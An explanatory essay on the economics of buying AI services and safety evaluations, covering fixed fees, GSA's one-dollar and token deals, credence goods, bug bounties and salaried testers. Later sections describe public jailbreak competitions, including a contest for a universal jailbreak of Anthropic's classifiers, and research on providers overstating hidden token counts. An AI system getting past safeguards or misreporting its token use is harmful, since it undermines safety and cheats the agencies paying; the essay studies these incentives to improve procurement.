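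In each case, the person deciding adds effort until another dollar's worth brings in only one more dollar. The prime marks in this table stand for the extra saving, damage or improvement from that last dollar of effort.

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Employee | ½λ[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | ½λβ′(i) = 1 |

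The contractor doesn't take the damage, b, into account, so it cuts costs too far. It also does too little to improve quality, because it gets only half the gain. The employee does take the damage into account, but she has only a weak incentive to cut costs or improve quality.

Suppose an evaluator could reuse last year's tests, which would save $100,000 but make the report worth $95,000 less to the public. Adapting the old tests would take $10,000 worth of effort. The evaluator could also develop a better method worth $80,000, which would take $30,000 worth of effort. The employee's λ is one half, so she gets a quarter of any net gain.

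| | Contractor on a fixed fee | Public employee |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse old tests (effort $10,000) | Receives $100,000, so does it | Would receive $1,250, so does not |
| Develop a better method (effort $30,000) | Receives $40,000, so does it | Would receive $20,000, so does not |
| Net gain to society | $45,000 | $0 |

Reusing the tests loses society $5,000, but the better method gains it $50,000, so the fixed-fee contractor is the better choice in this example even though it reuses tests. Hart and colleagues show that contractors always have lower costs in their model, while quality may be higher or lower. The case for using employees is strongest when the damage from cost-cutting nearly cancels the savings. Even then, employees are the better choice only if improvements matter little or employees have about as much reason to make them as contractors do.

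Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see the quality of the work, even though it could not prove it in court, so a contractor can expect payment for an improvement. This assumption fits safety evaluation badly. If officials cannot tell that a new method is better, they won't pay more for it, and a contractor that cares only about profit won't develop it. In the example, that would leave only the reused tests and a loss of $5,000.

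The model also excludes, by assumption, cuts whose harm exceeds the savings, though Hart and colleagues acknowledge that such cuts are possible. They may be common in safety evaluation. For example, the evaluator that stopped at 230 runs saved $100 by skipping a run worth about $1,000 to the public.

Competition can protect quality if customers can judge it and go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues consider this plausible for schools but probably wrong for health care. In AI, competition protects quality better for model services than for safety evaluation, because employees can compare two chatbots on the same task. The people a safety evaluation is meant to protect usually can't compare evaluators, and a government can replace a careless evaluator only if it finds out about the carelessness.

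The supplier in this model cares only about its own income, but the medical students on fixed payments in the experiments above gave patients far more treatment than a selfish person would have. Many evaluators are nonprofits whose staff chose the work because they worry about AI, so they may cut service less than the supplier in the model does.

### Savings in test reports and chatbots

Besides doing fewer or shorter runs, an evaluator on a fixed fee can save money by reusing old tests instead of building new ones. But a developer may have trained its model on tests that are public, so a good score may reflect memory more than ability. A contract that requires 50 test tasks does not prevent reuse, because 50 old tasks meet the requirement.

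A developer that sells unlimited access for a flat fee can also save money by limiting use, shortening answers or passing some questions to a cheaper model. If an employee asks 80 questions a week, answering them with a model that costs 5 cents a question instead of 20 saves the developer $12 a week.

Some of these savings are desirable. A small model may correct a paragraph's grammar as well as a large one, and fixed prices are supposed to encourage such savings. But when an employee asks a harder question, such as whether two clauses of a contract conflict, they may not notice that the answer has become worse.

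### The one-dollar deals

On August 6, 2025, GSA announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Within weeks it had similar deals for Anthropic's Claude at $1, Google's Gemini at 47 cents and xAI's Grok at 42 cents. The deals were part of OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide technology deals.

GSA set the ChatGPT price in 2025 by revising the price list of an existing contract. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that the contract, held by the reseller Carahsoft, covered products from more than 300 companies. GSA had added ChatGPT to it in June 2024.

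Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI services through the same Carahsoft contract, protested to GAO on August 15. It argued that unlimited use for $1 was out of line with commercial practice, would lock agencies in and would weaken future competition, and that the product did not meet federal security requirements. Its chief executive complained in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that the dollar bought only the user interface, and that agencies would still pay regular fees for the secure models. If so, the $1 price covered only part of what many agencies needed. As a competitor, however, Ask Sage had an obvious interest in stopping the deals. It soon protested the Gemini deal on much the same grounds, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

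GAO dismissed the ChatGPT protest on December 18, 2025 without deciding whether a $1 price was acceptable. It generally does not review changes to an agency's existing contracts. It makes an exception for changes that go beyond the scope of the original contract, but only an actual or prospective bidder can use it. Ask Sage did not qualify because it supplied Carahsoft and did not bid for the contract itself. GAO dismissed the protest against the Claude deal on the same day. The decisions leave companies that sell through a reseller with little chance of challenging a rival's below-cost price at GAO, even if they lose sales to it.

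The deals spread quickly. A GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). The number who used them may be much lower. OpenAI said it had over a million users in federal, state and local government. The orders are weak evidence that agencies valued the products, since an agency that expected to use one only occasionally would still have paid a dollar for it.

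GSA estimates that OneGov, which covers cloud services and other software as well as AI, has saved $1.6 billion in total, and attributes the savings to joint purchasing and less duplication. Such figures depend heavily on what the agencies would have bought otherwise. Suppose a chatbot normally costs $60 a month, and an agency gives it to 100,000 employees for $1. Compared with the normal price, the agency has saved $72 million in a year. But if it would have bought only 5,000 subscriptions at that price, its spending has fallen by $3.6 million. The other 95,000 employees benefit too, but probably by less than $60 a month each.

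The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini deals ran until September 30, 2026. Google's terms required agencies to renew at a price per user. OpenAI's subscriptions did not renew automatically, and its listed prices depended on the number of users. A GSA official said in August that some manufacturers had agreed to extend their temporary offers, FedScoop reported. Agencies moved to paying for ChatGPT by use in October.

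### A low price as an investment

A company that charges $1 for a service used by thousands of people is probably giving up profit on that sale to win later ones. Suppose it costs a developer $100 a year to serve one employee, and the ordinary price is $150. Over four years the developer would collect $600 and make a profit of $200. If it gives the first year away and charges $200 in each of the next three, it collects the same amount and makes the same profit. The agency pays the same total but may report a large saving in the first year.

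The developer loses $100 per employee in the free year and makes $300 over the next three years if the agency stays, so it needs at least a one-in-three chance of keeping the customer to break even. It can charge the higher price only if leaving is expensive. If a rival still offers the service for $150 a year, the agency would save $150 per employee over three years by switching, so it will stay only if retraining, moving files and lost work would cost at least that much.

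Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, thinks these switching costs are substantial. In a March 2026 paper quoted by FedScoop, she argued that they come mainly from "the disruption of unwinding months of institutional dependency". Agencies face no technical barrier to switching chatbots, but employees have built projects and habits around the one they know. She also noted that federal purchasing rules include a warning against below-cost entry prices, and predicted that agencies would lose their bargaining power by renewal. If an agency withdraws a popular tool, some employees may turn to unapproved ones. In a Thomson Reuters study, 27% of government professionals reported already using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

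Supporters of the deals reply that agencies could try the tools before committing much money. An office will struggle to judge what a chatbot is worth until its staff have used it. OpenAI said that OneGov had helped agencies understand how the tools could support their staff and plan for continued use. Greg Barbaccia, then the government's chief information officer, expected developers to base renewal prices on trial data showing how much each agency had used the tools and what it had cost to supply them.

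This argument works well for agencies that tried several products and recorded the results. The developers offered their discounts at the same time, so agencies could compare the products for almost nothing, with no obligation to renew. The argument is weaker for an agency that adopted one product and let its staff build their work around it, which made the product more expensive to leave. That agency learned whether it wanted a chatbot, but not whether another would have served it better.

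Some dependence is a sign that a tool is useful. If employees would miss a chatbot because it saves them an hour a day, the agency should be willing to pay for it. A high renewal price is a concern when the agency accepts it because switching is difficult rather than because the product is good.

### Evaluation contracts in Europe and Britain

Governments have not bought safety evaluations for a dollar in the same way. The prices they pay for evaluations are easier to find than the terms. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, sought outside evaluators in 2025. The Commission's tender notice, titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover kinds of risk, and the sixth covers software for testing models that act on their own.

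*Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by a procurement adviser, lists the budgets as €2 million for cyberattacks, €1.8 million each for weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, €1.2 million each for manipulation and wider social risks, and €1.08 million for the software. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the same total of €9.08 million, but *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on the tender site licitatia.ro, lists €9.33 million.

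The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the group that won the lot on weapons. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three other organisations as subcontractors. If all six organisations split the €1.8 million equally over the three-year term, each would receive €100,000 a year, which might pay for one researcher. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the lot on social risks with several partners and will work on it until the end of 2028.

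The notice describes the tasks but does not give a price per test, day or report. Some tasks would suit a fixed fee, such as holding workshops on possible risks and writing a standard reporting template. Contractors must also carry out complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a malicious user would. Nobody can know in advance how many evaluations the AI Office will need. Either the contractor accepts a fixed fee and bears the risk of more orders than expected, or the Commission pays for each order separately.

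The tender offers some protection against reused tests, because it lists developing new tests that only the Commission can see separately from adapting public ones. A contractor that delivered only public tests would clearly have failed to do part of the job. But a contractor could still deliver new tests of poor quality, which would be much harder to detect.

Britain's AISI buys outside work through its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2025 Rethink Priorities UK, a small organisation, won a £5 million contract to research and test models' hacking and autonomous abilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, scored 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. This weighting helps DSIT choose a supplier that promises good work, but it does not change how much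 the supplier earns for doing the work well once it has won.

DSIT's notice gives the value of that contract but not the form of payment, and the same is true of several smaller ones:

- SaferAI received a contract for £63,542.92 to review AISI's own methods of risk assessment. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) says there was no competition for technical reasons.
- The AI company Faculty won £298,630 of work on how attackers might get around models' safeguards, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024).
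- RAND Europe, a research institute, is the supplier in Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*, a £348,959 contract for ways to monitor AI risks to critical infrastructure.

All three have a fairly definite product, so a fixed fee for a deliverable would be a natural choice. Stotles' *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* comes closer to showing such a fee, because it lists deliverables for tests of chemical and biological abilities, including help with calibrating the software that grades models' answers. But the list does not show that the supplier receives a set price for each deliverable.

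Other British contracts look more open-ended. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's database of contracts, lists the value of one AISI purchase as £0 to £5.3 million, which suggests a ceiling on later orders rather than a fixed fee. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute, AISI's predecessor with the same initials, bought hacking tests and advice for £195,434. Contracts Finder (2024) shows that officials then changed the end date and raised the value to £293,151. The increase of exactly 50% would fit a supplier charging for its time, but the parties could also have agreed a second fixed fee.

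AISI has also paid for evaluations indirectly. Smarter Society holds a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations, according to Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*. The people who write those evaluations respond to the fund's terms, however AISI pays the administrator.

More recently, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* set out plans for a standing agreement with several suppliers of research on advanced AI. Suppliers that expect further orders have a reason to do careful work even on a fixed fee. The strength of this incentive depends on how well AISI can recognise careful work, which it is better placed to do than most buyers because it employs its own testers.

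## Payment per unit: tokens, test runs and reported flaws

A supplier paid per unit profits from every unit that sells for more than it costs, so the choice of unit determines what the supplier has a reason to increase. It also matters who counts the units.

A developer could charge for the same chatbot per employee, per question, per token or per finished task. California chose to pay per employee. In June, the California Governor's Office (2026) announced that state agencies can have Claude at half the usual price per seat, meaning per person with an account. Anthropic earns more when an agency opens more accounts. But unless it also charges for use, an extra question from someone who already has an account only adds to its costs. A supplier paid per unit receives a fixed fee for each one, so it is tempted to economise on what it provides for that fee.

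Because a token is so small, a developer paid per token can hardly skimp on any one token, except by using a cheaper model. But the developer can influence how many tokens an answer takes.

### The token deals of autumn 2026

OpenAI's agreement with GSA runs from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028 and takes 50% off the price of tokens. GSA lists no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI has also waived the licence fee it normally charges on top of usage, which is $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). At that price, licences for an agency with 10,000 accounts would cost $1.8 million a year. State, local and tribal governments can get the same terms.

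Anthropic first extended its offer of Claude at $1 per user by a month, then announced a 40% discount on tokens on October 27, also with no minimum purchase. Google has kept its flat price. It extended the Gemini deal twice, most recently to February 28, 2027, as FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reports. GSA's price list of late November therefore mixes two forms of payment:

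| Service | Price to federal agencies | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

An agency that has both ChatGPT and Gemini now pays for each further question to ChatGPT but not for those to Gemini. Until at least the end of February, it therefore has a reason to steer its staff towards Gemini, even for questions that ChatGPT would answer better.

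GSA describes the OpenAI price as stable for 27 months. However, the discount is a percentage off the standard price, so agencies would pay more if that price rose, and neither GSA's nor OpenAI's announcement mentions a cap on it. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* reports that a GSA official said in August that OneGov's AI prices would "eventually increase". Outsiders have little chance of checking how agencies are protected against increases, because only logged-in government users can download the detailed discount sheet mentioned in GSA's *OneGov IT*.

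The announcements give more detail about data and cost control. OpenAI promises not to train its models on what ChatGPT Enterprise users send or receive, and offers agencies usage estimates and spending controls. The estimates and controls should help, but OpenAI may earn more when agencies use more. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly.

MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports Anthropic's estimate that its agreement could save the government $1 billion. If the whole saving came from the 40% discount, governments would have to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at standard prices, and would still pay $1.5 billion. Savings estimated this way grow with the bill, so an agency that wasted tokens would appear to save more.

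### The price of a token and the cost of an answer

A model with a bigger discount and a lower price per token can still cost an agency more per task, because models differ in how many tokens they need. Suppose one model normally costs $10 per million tokens and is offered at half price, while another normally costs $15 and is offered at 40% off. The first now costs $5 per million tokens and the second $9. If the first uses 20,000 tokens on a typical task and the second uses 8,000, the task costs 10 cents with the first model and 7.2 cents with the second.

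If a developer later releases a model that uses twice as many tokens per task at the same price per token, the extra tokens cancel out the 50% discount. The new model may be worth the extra money, but a bill for tokens doesn't show what each task cost or how well the model did it. An agency can find out only by recording both.

### USAi's platform fee

GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try AI models. It was free from its launch in August 2025 until September 2026, when GSA began charging a platform fee "plus passthrough usage costs". GSA had planned the change in its fiscal year 2027 budget, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi*. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in May that GSA was working out what agencies gained from the platform and how large a team it would need to support them.

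This price combines a fee with the developers' charges for use. The fee can pay for GSA's staff, whose cost depends little on how many questions agencies ask. If GSA passes on the developers' charges without a markup, it earns nothing from extra use and has no reason to encourage waste, although the developers still have one. A fee can also deter an agency that would use the platform only a little, even if that use is worth more than it costs to serve.

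GSA justifies the charge by saying the service saves agencies months of buying and security approval. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture work, said in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* that GSA handles "most of the boring work". Palmer is also standardising telemetry, the automatic records of how people use a system. If these records include token counts, agencies could compare developers on the same basis, and GSA could check part of each bill against its own count.

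### When the seller knows what the buyer needs

Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer may be unable to judge this even afterwards. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) brought together the theory of such markets and distinguished unneeded work, too little work and billing for work never done. All three have close equivalents in AI.

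| Abuse | At a garage | In a model service | In a safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded work | Replacing a sound part | Padding answers or repeating steps | Repeating tests whose results are known |
| Too little work | Patching a part that will soon fail | Giving a hard question to a weak model | Stopping before a likely flaw appears |
| Billing for work not done | Charging for a part the mechanic never fitted | Overstating the number of tokens | Charging for runs that never took place |

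Payment per token gives developers a motive to have their models do unneeded work. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) argues that it can encourage wordiness. The motive is stronger with agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, because nobody reads most of what they write. A FedScoop opinion piece, *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*, complains that under the OpenAI deal the vendor earns more when an agent loops through extra steps, and argues for paying for outcomes instead. Its author, who used to assess services for the Defense Department, admits to not being neutral.

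AI agents can waste tokens unintentionally. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a case in which agents talked to one another endlessly, and mention a student who accidentally used up a whole course's token budget. Under payment by use, the buyer pays for such accidents, and the developer has less reason to prevent them than under a flat fee.

It is unclear how much developers act on this motive to pad answers. Customers dislike padding and can compare products. A developer that is short of computing capacity also gains little from padding, because the same chips could serve another paying customer. If the discounted price of a token is below the cost of supplying it, extra tokens lose the developer money, so it has a motive to keep answers short.

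### Which model answers the question

Too little work is harder for a user to spot than a long answer. Suppose, as before, that a supplier can use a small model at 5 cents a question or a large one at 20 cents, and that only the large one handles hard questions well. The supplier can tell which questions are hard, but the user can't. The supplier's choice then depends on its profit from each model.

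| Price per question, small and large model | Profit, small model | Profit, large model | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 and 30 cents | 2.5 cents | 10 cents | Large model for everything |
| 15 and 25 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents | Small model for everything |
| 12 and 27 cents | 7 cents | 7 cents | No reason to prefer either |

With the first pair of prices, which add 50% to each cost, the supplier wastes 15 cents of computing on every easy question. With the second, it gives poor answers to the hard questions. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a supplier has no motive to do either if it earns the same profit on both models, so even a selfish supplier can be trusted to give each question the model it needs. A supplier that adds the same percentage to all its costs, as many businesses do, will earn more from the large model and so tends to use it on questions that don't need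 it.

Equal profits work only if the buyer can verify which model answered. If it can't, the supplier can use the small model, charge the large model's price of 27 cents and make a profit of 22 cents. Economists use the term "verifiability" for a buyer's ability to check what the seller supplied.

The alternative is liability, which obliges the supplier to solve the buyer's problem. Suppose the supplier charges 20 cents per question and must refund any wrong answer. On an easy question, it makes 15 cents by using the small model. On a hard question, it breaks even with the large model and loses 5 cents with the small one, because of the refund. The supplier therefore picks the right model each time, and the buyer doesn't need to know which one it used.

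*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment that tested the theory with 936 participants playing buyers and sellers. According to the theory, either liability or verifiability is enough to make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference and verifiability at best a minor one. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient.

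If the result carries over to AI, a bill that lists every model and token will protect an agency less than a right to a refund. Refunds are practical when someone can show that an answer was wrong, as with a form the model filled in incorrectly, but much less practical for advice or drafting, where people disagree about what a good answer is. They are even less practical for safety evaluation, because the contract may have ended by the time anyone finds a missed flaw.

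Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give an example of how a supplier can lower quality to save money. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become worse at complex engineering. Boris Cherny, who created the tool, attributed this to two changes, which let the model adjust the length of its own reasoning and set its default effort level to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret the changes as raising Anthropic's profit at users' expense. But the changes were also meant to make answers faster, which many users want, so the example is only weak evidence of a motive to skimp. A developer paid for each token would have less to gain from reducing effort this way.

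### Who counts the tokens

The developer normally counts the tokens and sends the bill. The user cannot check the count from the text of the answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce "evaluation" as one token or two, and the user sees the same word either way.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that charging per token gives a provider both a motive and an opportunity to overstate the number of tokens, and that users cannot prove it. If the provider had to reveal how the model generated the text, finding the most profitable false count that avoids suspicion would be computationally hard. Even so, Velasco and colleagues wrote a fairly simple program that overcharged users substantially and still produced plausible records. They propose charging per character, which anyone can count. Providers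 would then gain nothing from a false count, but would still earn more from longer answers.

Charges for reasoning tokens are harder to check because many services do not show all of these tokens. If an answer uses 500 visible tokens and 4,500 hidden ones, at $10 per million, the true charge is 5 cents. A provider that overstated the hidden tokens by 20% would add 0.9 cents to the charge, or $9,000 over a million such questions, and the answers would look the same.

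*CoIn* (Sun et al., 2025) proposes a way to check counts of hidden tokens. The provider would record a mathematical fingerprint of each one, and an outside auditor would use these records to check the number of tokens and whether the reasoning is relevant to the question. In experiments, the method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. It needs the provider's cooperation, so an agency would have to require it in the contract.

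These studies show that providers could overstate tokens, but not that any provider does. A large developer would also take a big risk by overbilling a federal customer. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly overbills the US government can owe three times the damage plus penalties, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. The law discourages inventing tokens much more than padding answers, because a developer that pads its answers does supply the tokens it bills for.

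### The case for paying by use

Despite these problems, payment by use has two advantages over the nominal prices it replaced. An agency that pays roughly what a service costs can find out whether the service is worth that much, which it could not do under the dollar deals. The developer also has no first-year loss to recover from later customers, unless the discounted price is below cost.

An agency that pays by token also avoids paying for unused accounts. Suppose 1,000 employees have chatbot accounts but only 300 use them in a given month. At $30 per seat, the agency pays $30,000, or $100 per active user. If each active user uses $40 worth of tokens, paying by token costs $12,000. It would cost more than seats only if average use rose above $100 per active user. Agencies with many occasional users therefore gain most from paying by token, and those with mostly heavy users may do better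 with seats.

If the agency gives each office its own budget, a team that runs an agent overnight also has a reason to ask whether a cheaper model would be good enough.

When a contract has no minimum purchase, an agency can leave at any time without wasting money it has already committed. It can also move its work gradually, for example by sending a tenth of its questions to a rival and comparing the results. Habits and projects still tie staff to one chatbot, but the contract does not tie them further. GSA says that OneGov does not lock agencies in, and that they must still get quotes and follow the normal competition rules when they order. Some agencies have used the OneGov deals as a starting point for negotiating their own contracts.

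A developer paid per unit earns nothing unless people use its product, so it has a reason to keep the service reliable and useful after the agency has signed the contract. Under a flat fee, the developer would save money if employees stopped using the service.

### Bills that are hard to predict

Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that, according to the consultancy Gartner, the cost of paying by use is hard to predict because vendors are not open about how they calculate and bill for tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another consultancy, says that a few "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

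Suppose 900 of an agency's employees each use $2 worth of tokens a month and the other 100, who run coding agents, each use $150 worth. The monthly bill is $16,800, and the heavy users account for 89% of it. The bill would rise to $18,600 if all the light users doubled their use, but to $31,800 if the heavy users did. A budget officer therefore needs to know how the heavy users plan to use the models, and a forecast based on the number of accounts will be of little help.

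Usage figures from the cheap year are also an unreliable guide to future use. Anthropic said in October that federal civilian agencies' use of Claude had grown about 20-fold in a year, and that weekly users of its government version had increased eightfold since February. Much of that growth came while extra use cost agencies nothing. Use may fall now that agencies pay for it, or AI agents may push it much higher.

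An unexpected bill is a bigger problem for a federal agency than for most companies, because US law forbids agencies from spending more than Congress has given them. The simplest protection is a spending limit, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that limits also cause waste. When an agent reaches its limit halfway through a task, the buyer has paid for the tokens without getting a usable result.

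Hamri and Talgam-Cohen developed a method for dividing a limited budget among agents that work on different parts of a project. An AI model estimates how much the quality of each part would improve with more money, and a conventional algorithm then finds the best division. In experiments, this kept quality closer to what an unlimited budget would produce than letting an AI model divide the money directly. The advantage was largest on complex projects with tight budgets, which went as low as 30% of what the agents would otherwise have spent. A method like this gets better results from a fixed budget, but an agency still has to decide how large the budget should be.

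### Paying evaluators per run, report or flaw

In safety evaluation, the unit of payment determines whether the buyer or the evaluator controls the number of units. An evaluator paid per run can increase its payment by doing more runs. In the earlier example, the evaluator received $120 for each run that cost it $100, and it kept going until it reached the contract's ceiling. An evaluator paid per report can't increase its payment this way if the buyer decides how many reports to order.

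Payment per report suits a government that cannot predict how many models it will need to test, because it can order three reports in a quiet year and 12 in a busy one. But the fee for each report is the same however much testing the evaluator does, so the buyer risks getting too little testing rather than too much. Paying per report also gives the evaluator a reason to suggest separate reports on matters that belong together, such as a model's hacking ability and the safeguards meant to restrain it.

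Payment per flaw looks more attractive because it rewards findings instead of effort. Software companies have long paid such rewards, known as bug bounties, to outsiders who report security holes. This form of payment gives evaluators no reason to do easy, pointless runs, but it encourages them to look for whatever flaws are quickest to find.

Suppose a tester has 40 hours to spend on a model. She can look for shallow flaws, such as a new wording that makes the model swear, and find one every two hours. Or she can spend all 40 hours looking for a way around the safeguards against biological weapons, with a 50% chance of success. If the bounty is $500 per flaw, she earns $10,000 from the shallow search and an average of $250 from the serious one. If fixing each shallow flaw is worth $1,000 to the public and fixing the serious flaw is worth $1 million, the shallow search produces $20,000 of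 public benefit and the serious search an average of $500,000.

To make the search for the serious flaw pay as well as the search for shallow ones, the buyer would have to offer $20,000 for it, and more to a tester who can't afford a 50% chance of earning nothing for a week's work. A single price per flaw rewards many shallow findings over a few serious ones, but a price that rises steeply with severity can correct this. The buyer must then be able to judge severity, and the tester must trust it to judge fairly, since the buyer saves money by classing a serious flaw as minor.

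### Prize rules and turnout in public competitions

Public red-teaming competitions, in which anyone may try to make a model misbehave, show how much work prizes can attract. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with Britain's AISI, offering $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI models. More than 60,000 succeeded, so the prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack.

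The low figure partly reflects what the organisers counted. Attacks that worked on one model or task often worked on others too, so 60,000 successes represent far fewer separate weaknesses. If a government paid a bounty for each success, it could pay for the same weakness thousands of times. Paying only the first person to report each weakness avoids this, but it encourages participants to report quickly instead of investigating how far the problem extends. Someone also has to decide whether two attacks exploit the same weakness.

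Anthropic rewarded depth in a public test of its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers. Participants had to get past eight levels, each with a different forbidden question. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single method, known as a universal jailbreak. Breaking one level earned nothing. The larger prize encouraged participants to look for a universal jailbreak, which would be the most useful to a real attacker, rather than a collection of separate tricks.

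The turnout was large for the money. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the test, and Anthropic paid four of them a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time. Some of the 335 who were paid nothing presumably took part for fun or reputation, and fewer people might come back if a government relied on such competitions regularly. Prizes are also poorly suited to tests that need secret information or unreleased models, since the buyer cannot open those to everyone.

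A bounty competition costs little if nobody finds a flaw, but the result is hard to interpret. In an earlier private test of a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This is fairly strong evidence that the prototype resisted universal jailbreaks, because Anthropic recorded how many people tried and for how long. Without those figures, an unclaimed prize might only mean that it was too small to interest anyone who could have won it. A government that offers bounties therefore needs to pay for, or at least require, a record of failed searches, because paying per flaw gives nobody a reason to keep one.

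## Salaries and reimbursed costs: testing by public staff and open-ended contracts

A salaried tester earns the same whether or not she finds a serious flaw, so she has no financial reason to cut a search short or hide that she found nothing. Reimbursing an evaluator's costs has much the same effect, because the government keeps any money saved when the evaluator tests less, whereas an evaluator on a fixed fee would keep that money as profit.

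Salaried testers and contractors whose costs are reimbursed also gain little from finishing. The testers get their next salary whether or not this month's report is ready. A contractor that receives a fixed fee on top of its costs has slightly more reason to finish if other paying work is waiting, because it earns the same fee sooner and can move its staff to that work.

### Why reimbursed costs can grow

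A public testing team can't spend more than its budget or do more than its staff are willing and able to do, while a contractor can keep billing up to the contract's ceiling and then ask the government to raise it.

Under full reimbursement, the government pays what each run costs. In the earlier model, even an evaluator that cares only slightly about the public would then keep testing as long as another run had any value. With the same figures as before, the 1,000th run would cost the government $100 and benefit the public by about 44 cents. The contractor may also have selfish reasons to continue, because billable hours keep its staff busy between other jobs and tools built at the government's expense may help it win other customers.

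US law also bans fees set as a percentage of actual cost, which would reward contractors for spending more. Under a 10% fee, a contractor that expected to spend $500,000 would earn $20,000 more by spending $700,000, and would lose $10,000 by finding a way to save $100,000. With a fee fixed at $50,000, it would earn the same fee in either case.

The ban also covers subcontracts, unless the main contract has a firm fixed price. In that case the main contractor pays for a subcontractor's overspending, so it has a strong reason to prevent it. The administration's *FAR Overhaul* keeps the ban in almost the same words as the older regulation, *16.102 Policies* (2026). Both versions cite statutes, which only Congress can change.

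A fee may still depend on the estimated cost. An earlier version of the civilian statute, OpenJurist's *41 USC 254*, generally caps the fee at 10% of the estimate. That gives a contractor a reason to submit a high estimate, though not to overspend afterwards. An overrun may help the contractor later if officials use the cost of one contract to estimate the cost of the next.

### Staff who care about the mission

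People on a flat salary may work hard because they care about what their organisation is trying to do, which *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) calls its mission. The paper starts from the observation that many people in public services and nonprofits have this motivation.

In the model, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is also the chance of success, and it costs her e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, but can offer a fixed wage and a bonus, b, for success. Success is worth π to the employer and also gives the worker satisfaction that she values at θ.

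The worker chooses the effort e that maximizes e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is e = b + θ. A dollar's worth of satisfaction therefore motivates her as much as a dollar of bonus, but costs the employer nothing. If she has no better offer elsewhere, the best bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if she cares about success at least as much as the employer does.

Suppose that the unit is $1 million and that a successful evaluation is worth 0.4, or $400,000, to a public agency.

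| Value the tester places on success | Best bonus | Chance of success | Agency's expected gain, before salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | 20% | $40,000 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 30% | $90,000 |
| $400,000 | $0 | 40% | $160,000 |

The bonuses in the table work only if the agency can tell whether an evaluation succeeded. If it can't, it has nothing to base a bonus on, and the chance of success is just θ, which is zero for the first tester, 20% for the second and 40% for the third. Motivated staff are therefore especially valuable in safety evaluation, where a missed flaw may stay hidden.

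The value of θ depends on the employer as well as the worker. A tester who wants to stop terrorists from using AI to build weapons will work harder for an agency with that aim than for one that mainly wants to keep American AI ahead of China's. Besley and Ghatak show that in a freely working labour market, people end up with employers who share their mission, because a well-matched pair produces more and can always agree on terms that leave both better off. An employer can also increase effort by compromising on the mission, for instance by letting testers choose some of the risks they investigate.

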